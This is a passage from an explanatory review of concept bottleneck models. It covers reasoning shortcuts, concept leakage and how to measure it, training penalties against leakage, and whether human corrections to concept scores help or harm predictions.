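Bottleneck models are much less prone to this problem when every concept has a label, but Marconato and colleagues expect it to occur when concept labels are scarce. A Logic Explained Network or other learned label predictor would then have extra freedom, because the rule can change along with the concepts. For example, if the "black wing" unit responded to brown wings, the network could learn a rule with ¬black wing where the correct rule has black wing.

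### What rules shortcuts out

Let α be an assignment that turns each combination of true concept values c into a combination of predicted ones, and let f be the fixed rule. The assignment fits the training data if

f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data.

For encoders that give definite values, the number of shortcuts is the number of assignments that pass this test, minus one for the intended assignment. If this number is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts, according to a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) that Marconato and colleagues restate in their 2025 overview. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an input that determines the concepts, concepts that determine the answer, and a rule layer that becomes less confident when it receives a mixture of two concept lists with different answers.

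The count depends on the rule, on the combinations in the training data, on the training loss and on the assignments that the encoder is able to learn. For the four digits, the effect of extra information is easy to calculate:

| Training information | Assignments that fit | Shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 | 59 |
| the same, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
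| the same two sums, and the products 20 and 6 | 4 | 3 |
| the same two sums, and 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, ten pairs of values add up to 9 and six add up to 5, giving 60 assignments. In the last row, 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the value of the 5. The 4 and the 3 follow from it, and then the 2. In these two examples, learning sums and products together does not leave only the intended assignment, although the overview states that it does. An encoder that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, and one that swaps 2 and 3 still gets 5 and 6. Adding the comparison would exclude both swaps.

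Full digit addition has no shortcuts when the encoder handles each picture separately, because two pictures of the same digit d must add up to 2d, and only the value d does that. Equal pairs don't rule out shortcuts for "exclusive or", which gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The dune starling's rule has this form. If a network were trained only on species labels, its "black wing" unit could respond to brown wings and its "hooked bill" unit to straight bills, and the rule would still accept exactly the right birds. An unrestricted encoder can map each of the four combinations to either of the two that give the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, 15 of which are shortcuts, even with every combination in the training data.

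#### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but an encoder flexible enough to treat every combination differently may need labels for all of them. Changing the rule can help in driving, where a designer could add that red and green lights can't both be on, but the rules of arithmetic are fixed. Penalizing failure to reconstruct the picture stops an encoder from giving two digits the same value, but the encoder can still swap their values.

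*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares each picture with a few labelled examples of each concept. The encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the closer that vector is to a concept's labelled examples, the more probable the concept. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for the digits in the even-odd task rose from 4 to 96 percent. In a task with patterns of shapes, it rose from 25 to 94 percent. The method assumes that pictures of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for digits than for "obstacle" in a street scene. According to the 2025 overview, none of the remedies tried on the driving scenes prevents every shortcut.

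#### Reporting that a concept is uncertain

When the data fit more than one meaning of a concept, one way to reveal the ambiguity is to train several networks and compare their concepts. Suppose one network labels pictures of a 4 and a 5 correctly, while another labels them 3 and 6, and both predict a sum of 9 with certainty. Averaging their predictions gives the first picture a 50 percent chance of being a 4 and a 50 percent chance of being a 3, so a user can see that the digit is in doubt. Agreement between the networks does not prove that their concepts are correct, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

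A single network often cannot represent this uncertainty. If it independently assigns a probability of one half to each candidate for each digit, the combinations 4 + 6 and 3 + 5 also receive 25 percent each, and the probability of the correct sum falls to 50 percent. Training on the answers therefore favours a confident encoder, whether or not it is right. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes two methods designed to reveal this uncertainty: bears, which averages an ensemble of networks, and NeSyDM, which uses a diffusion model.

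### Concepts tied to example pictures

Prototype-Grounded Concept Models, from the 2026 paper by Colamonaco and colleagues, let a person inspect what a concept has come to mean. They use concept labels in training, and their predictions take four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair in a portrait or one digit in a pair.
2. A selector compares each part with a stored set of example pictures, called prototypes, and chooses the most similar.
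3. The part takes over the concepts listed for that prototype.
4. The label predictor computes the answer from the concepts, rounded to 0 or 1.

The prototypes and their concepts form a *concept alignment table*. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like either of them". Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real part from the training data. It also recomputes the prototype's internal vector from its picture, so the vector cannot contain information that the picture lacks.

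A prototype that shows a 1 but has the concept "digit is 5" is easy to spot in a table of prototypes and their concepts. To test repairs, Colamonaco and colleagues trained models on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels. Removing the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test data from 92.9 to 96.9 percent, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 percent. Unlike an intervention on a single prediction, each edit corrects the model for all later pictures.

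The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On CUB, it identified 63.4 percent of the birds, compared with 63.6 percent for an ordinary bottleneck, and predicted the concepts equally well. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was about 3 points lower and its task accuracy 1 point lower. More prototypes make the model more accurate but give a person more pictures to check.

The table only partly shows what a concept means. A neural network computes the similarity between pictures, and a reader can see which prototype it selected but not which features made the two pictures alike. Segmentation narrows down the possible features, because pixels outside a part cannot affect that part's concepts. For the birds, however, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part instead of segmenting it, so the prototype for "black tail" is a picture of an entire bird and cannot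 show whether the model uses the tail.

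## Concept leakage and whether it does harm

A concept score can be correct for every photograph and still give the label predictor information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose a collection contains two equally common species, both with black wings. The true value of "black wing" is 1 for every bird, so it cannot help to tell the species apart. But if the encoder always gives the first species a score of 0.95 and the second a score of 0.85, the scores differ by species. Both still round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. A label predictor that computes the probability of the first species as σ(100(c − 0.9)) gets about 99 percent for birds of that species and 1 percent for the others, so it classifies every bird correctly from this score alone.

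This extra information is concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds. With Cᵢ for a concept's true value, Ĉᵢ for its predicted score and Y for the answer, they are:

- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for some other concept j.

The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When two species are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about the species. Knowing the true value of "black wing" or the rounded score removes none of this uncertainty, while knowing the unrounded score removes all of it.

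The problem becomes visible when a person corrects the concept scores. If the person confirms that a bird of the second species has black wings, the concept's score rises from 0.85 to 1, and the model assigns the bird to the first species with near certainty. Confirming the concept for every bird lowers the model's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, even though every confirmation is correct.

Parisini and colleagues deliberately produced leakage in a small task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is c₁ ∨ c₂. With a concept-loss weight λ of only 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept. This happens because the answer is yes even when only the second concept is true, so in that case a higher score for the first concept makes the answer easier to predict. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the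 answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the first concept's true value removes 0.31 bits, while a score that copied the answer would remove all 0.81.

### Leakage without training on the answer

Joint training rewards the encoder for adding useful information to its scores, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the encoder without the task labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed in 2021 that this is not enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every picture. They trained the encoder first and froze it before training the label predictor. The concepts should have allowed no better than 50 percent accuracy, but the model reached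 69 percent.

Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. A three and a seven are both "not a four", but one may look more like a four than the other. The two scores correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction in which the pictures varied, and a classifier that used only this direction told odd from even with 86 percent accuracy. A useful score is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself matters. The predicted probability of "increased tremor" could help a model diagnose Parkinson's disease even if tremor and the disease were unrelated in the data.

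*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result for two artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to nearly 50 percent when the scores were rounded.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In the earlier three-concept task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the concepts were independent and the answer was yes if at least two were true. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random yes case scores higher than a random no case. With the true values of only two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because half the yes cases and half the no cases have exactly one of the two true and cannot be told apart. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, but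 it should have been 0.5 because the concepts were independent.

Giving the model an unnamed third unit did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes held information about the two named ones. Removing correlations between concepts did not prevent leakage either, since one variable can determine another without being correlated with it. For example, if s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, s determines s², but the two are uncorrelated.

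### Why rounding does not settle the matter

Rounding removed the leak in the two-species example. Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard model, meaning one that passes on only zeros and ones and whose two parts are trained independently, cannot leak "by definition". Independent training matters as much as the restriction to zeros and ones, because an encoder's mistakes can also carry information.

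Suppose both species have the same 50 concepts. The encoder detects all of them in the first species, but independently misses each one in 10 percent of photographs of the second. Concept accuracy is then 95 percent. The chance that the encoder detects all 50 concepts in a photograph of the second species is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent. A label predictor that predicts "second species" whenever any concept is absent is therefore right 99.7 percent of the time, using only zeros and ones. Sequential and joint training can produce such a predictor, but independent training cannot because it fits the label predictor to true concept values, which contain none of the encoder's mistakes.

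In a related result, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about pictures of digits than one might expect. Each concept records only which side of a boundary a picture lies on, but several boundaries together narrow down its position.

Some hard models draw their zeros and ones at random instead of rounding. Park trains models that sample each concept with its predicted probability and average the resulting answers. In principle, this averaging can reintroduce leakage. Suppose the label predictor gives the first species a probability of 5/9 when "black wing" is present and 0 when it is absent. For the scores 0.95 and 0.85, its average probability is 0.95 × 5/9 ≈ 0.53 and 0.85 × 5/9 ≈ 0.47, so with enough samples the more probable species is always the right one.

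Hard concepts also have a drawback, because rounding discards legitimate information about how certain the encoder is. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) kept the concepts binary but predicted them one after another, so that each prediction could take the earlier ones into account. In Park's comparison on the CUB birds, this design reached 69.2 percent accuracy and an ordinary hard model reached 67.3 percent. Predicting concepts in sequence preserves the relations between them, but it cannot supply a concept missing from the list. To make up for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, which brings back the problem of unnamed information.

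### How to measure it

Parisini and colleagues turn the two definitions into scores. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as

task leakageᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

leakage between conceptsᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ))).

H is entropy, as before. Dividing by H(y) expresses the excess as a share of the uncertainty about the answer. For the two species, the task score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores strongly predict how models differ when people correct concepts, much better than earlier measures do. They trace leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concept loss, an incomplete concept list, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a label predictor too simple for the task.

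These leakage measures can still miss leakage, because each is computed on one concept or one pair of concepts at a time. Suppose both species have black wings and grey legs, and the model scores each of these two concepts 0.95 or 0.85 at random, but the two scores are always equal for the first species and always different for the second. Together, the scores identify the species of every bird. Both measures are still 0, because neither score alone helps identify the species and neither predicts the other over the whole collection.

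The difference can also miss leakage when the encoder loses some of the concept's own information. Suppose a concept's true value holds 0.3 bits about the answer, and a poor encoder preserves only 0.1 of those bits but adds 0.2 bits of other information. The predicted concept then also holds 0.3 bits, so the difference is 0. The scores also measure what the concepts contain, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

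#### Shuffling the labels

Park's test avoids estimating mutual information. It retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that each image receives another image's complete list of labels. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer describe the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

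On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Park's own model and an ordinary hard model scored 1 percent, which is chance. The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues scored 5 percent. A label-free model scored 65 percent, almost as high as with the real labels. It standardises its 892 continuous concept scores before passing them to a linear layer, and standardising magnifies even tiny differences between images. The scores presumably act as random combinations of the image features, from which the linear layer can recover the class.

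The label-free result is strong evidence of leakage, but a result at chance is weaker evidence that a model has none, because shuffling the labels may remove the conditions under which a model leaks. With shuffled labels, an encoder can do no better than give every picture the same score for a concept, equal to the concept's frequency. It can leak through distances from a boundary or patterns of mistakes only if it has learned to respond to the pictures, as an encoder trained on real labels has.

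Park therefore adds a second test, which compares the model's accuracy using its own predicted concepts with its accuracy using all the true values. The true values raised accuracy for the hard and stochastic models but sharply lowered it for the label-free model, much as Skirzyński and colleagues found for robots with machine-made labels. The test detects leakage that corrections remove, but not information in a side channel, which no correction removes.

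### A penalty on leaked information

If leakage can be measured during training, the training loss can include it. Moreau and colleagues do this in f-CBM, a model for texts, either alone or paired with images. The difficulty is that mutual information is usually estimated by sorting scores into bins and counting. A tiny change in a score normally leaves it in the same bin, so the count gives training no direction in which to improve. f-CBM uses a smooth estimate instead:

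1. It places a narrow bell curve at each example's score for a concept. Adding up the curves gives a density p̂(s), which is high where scores are common.
2. It does the same for each class separately, which gives p̂(s | y).
3. It averages log[p̂(sᵢ | yᵢ) / p̂(sᵢ)] over the examples. This estimates the information that the score holds about the class.
4. It subtracts the same estimate for the concept's labels, divides by H(y) and squares the result. This is the penalty.

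In the two-species example, the scores near 0.95 all belong to the first species. Their density within that species is twice their density in the whole collection, so the log ratio is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If training moves the two groups of scores together, the ratio approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0. Squaring also penalises a score that contains less information than its label, so the encoder cannot avoid the penalty by ignoring the concept. The penalty's weight starts at zero and grows during training, which gives the encoder time to learn the concepts.

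f-CBM also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and class and adds up the curves' values. For example, the evidence that "championships" provides for sports news can level off once the score is high. A linear predictor cannot represent this, so training may bend the concept scores themselves to compensate.

On a news task with four classes, adding the penalty reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.0 percent. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty does not target it. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept is irrelevant to all three. By the end, these differences had nearly disappeared.

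The results for birds are more mixed. Moreau and colleagues used 15 species and two sizes of the CLIP model:

| Model | Accuracy, small CLIP | Task leakage | Accuracy, large CLIP | Task leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Label-free | 69.8% | 0.063 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

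f-CBM is about 13 points more accurate than the independent model, but with the large CLIP it leaks more, contrary to the paper's statement that it leaks least on every dataset. It also predicts the bird concepts less accurately than the independent model with both sizes of CLIP.

Because f-CBM is trained to lower its leakage score, correcting its concept values is a better test than the score itself. On the news task, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as true concept values replaced predicted ones. The independent model's accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly. But the "true" values are themselves similarity scores from models such as CLIP. If those scores already contain class information that the concept's name does not cover, the penalty does not count that information as leakage.

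### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga divides the case against leakage into three claims: that it makes corrections unreliable, makes models uninterpretable and makes models unsafe. His 2026 paper argues against the first two.

The argument assumes that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, based on the evidence in an earlier section. It also assumes that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, which Espinosa Zarlenga supports by citing user studies. An accurate model then needs information about the answer that the true concepts lack. By definition, that information can reach the label predictor only as leakage, either in the concept representations or beside them. A developer can avoid the need for leakage only by finding the missing concepts or by accepting a less accurate model, which may be reasonable in medicine.

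The more contentious premise is that such leakage can be *benign*. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. With R for all the remainders together, he sets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything that the input says about the answer and the concepts do not.
- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the answer as the true concept does.

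To encourage both, he adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the loss on the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. If corrections replace exactly the concept part, the label predictor then receives C and R. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix the first term on the right, so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency. The derivation assumes localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that localisation tends to follow because networks favour simple solutions. During training, the correct concept value always appears in the same place, and using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

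An experiment with an ordinary network supports this. He overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when computing L_int, but never trained them to predict the concepts. The units still learned to predict them, with an average AUC of 81 percent, and correcting the units' values raised the network's accuracy.

The main evidence comes from bird models given only 22 concepts. Without the extra term L_int, several leaky designs, including a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units, gained nothing from corrections. With a large weight on L_int, all of them improved as concepts were corrected, and the hybrid stayed far more accurate than an independent model. When the models had all 112 concepts, even the leaky designs trained without L_int benefited from corrections. Incomplete concept lists therefore make leakage necessary and corrections less reliable.

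Whether leakage does harm also depends on where the model stores the leaked information. In a test on AwA2 that used only 9 of its 85 animal concepts, L_int made models with one number per concept more accurate than independent models before any corrections. But these models lost accuracy as concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote the number that held the leaked information. Hybrids and concept embedding models, which store this information elsewhere, did not have this problem.

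### Corrections that do harm halfway

L_int trains a model for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but in practice a person may check three concepts out of fifty. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it partly revises his own position.

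They first prove that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that a correction helps, by constructing a model with one named concept C and one missing concept U, each true half the time and independent of the other. The target is Y = C + bU. The encoder gets C wrong with a small probability p. The side channel encodes U indirectly as z, which is 1 if the *predicted* concept and U differ and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor recovers U by comparing z with the concept it receives, then computes Y.

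Take b = 10 and a case in which C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11. The encoder wrongly predicts that C is 0:

| | Concept received | z | U as recovered | Answer | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The correction fixes the concept but makes the label predictor misread the side channel, because z was computed from the wrong concept and has not changed. With p = 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires. Reducing p brings the model arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and increasing b makes the harm arbitrarily large.

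The theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it has less bearing on L_int as a training method. In this example, L_int would favour a side channel that stores U directly, since the loss after correction would then be zero and every correction would help. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations alone can ensure useful corrections, because the result also depends on the label predictor.

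Verghese and colleagues tested the training method on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, training hybrid models with 32 unnamed numbers on each list. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss on the test photographs after each step. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 with ordinary training but lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. However, in 91.2 percent of the orders, the loss was above its starting value at some point.

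That percentage overstates the harm because it counts any rise in loss above 0.00000001. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to reducing the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. These are averages over the test set, so the rise may be much larger for individual birds. The final benefit is also tiny. Loss falls by only 0.0019 after 50 corrections, perhaps because the attribute labels for single photographs are noisy and the side channel already holds most of the information needed. With L_int, corrections came closer to being harmless than to being useful here.

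When correcting only some of the concepts does harm, the likely cause is that the label predictor was not trained on such inputs. During training, it receives either predicted concepts with a side channel that matches them, or the true values of all concepts. A list with three corrected concepts and 47 predicted ones fits neither pattern. This can also happen with a complete concept list if someone corrects one concept but leaves a related one unchanged. Harm was more common and larger when the concept list left more of the label unexplained.

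Verghese and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

Training cannot check every possible set of corrected concepts, since 50 concepts have 2⁵⁰ subsets, so it samples five steps per batch. The penalty term can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by predicting concepts differently. Together with L_int, the term reduced the largest rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any rise from 91.2 to 51.4 percent, while accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78 percent. The sampled orders are random, but people tend to check particular concepts first, so a model could still respond badly to the corrections it receives in use.

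### What happens to explanations and safety

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the term in a way that evidence could refute. By the usual measures, his hybrid does well. It predicts concepts almost as accurately as an independent model (an AUC of 93.7 percent compared with 93.9). He also listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts. A hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

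The five largest weights are only a small part of the model, though. The hybrid also has 500 unnamed units, and many small weights can add up to a large effect. Much of the hybrid's lead in accuracy over the independent model comes from these units, which can't be included in an explanation that uses only named concepts.

He also argues that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the first. But if the answer depends only on the named concepts, and their scores carry no extra information, those scores fully explain why the model gave that answer, even when it is wrong. A leaky model gives up this second kind of explanation in exchange for accuracy. That may be a good exchange for a user who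 mainly wants the right species, but someone checking whether a model relies on something it should not loses the main reason for using a bottleneck.

On safety, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail when new data differ from the training data. He also accepts that it can help a model exploit accidental correlations, but he regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example that is harder to dismiss. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases those signs, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated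 to the grade.

Moving the signs of spread into a side channel and training with L_int and L_mono would make the doctor's correction safer. But she would still see only the grade and the other listed concepts, so she could not tell that the model had inferred spread or correct that inference if it was wrong. Adding spread as a concept would let her do both, but only if someone has noticed it is missing and can label it.
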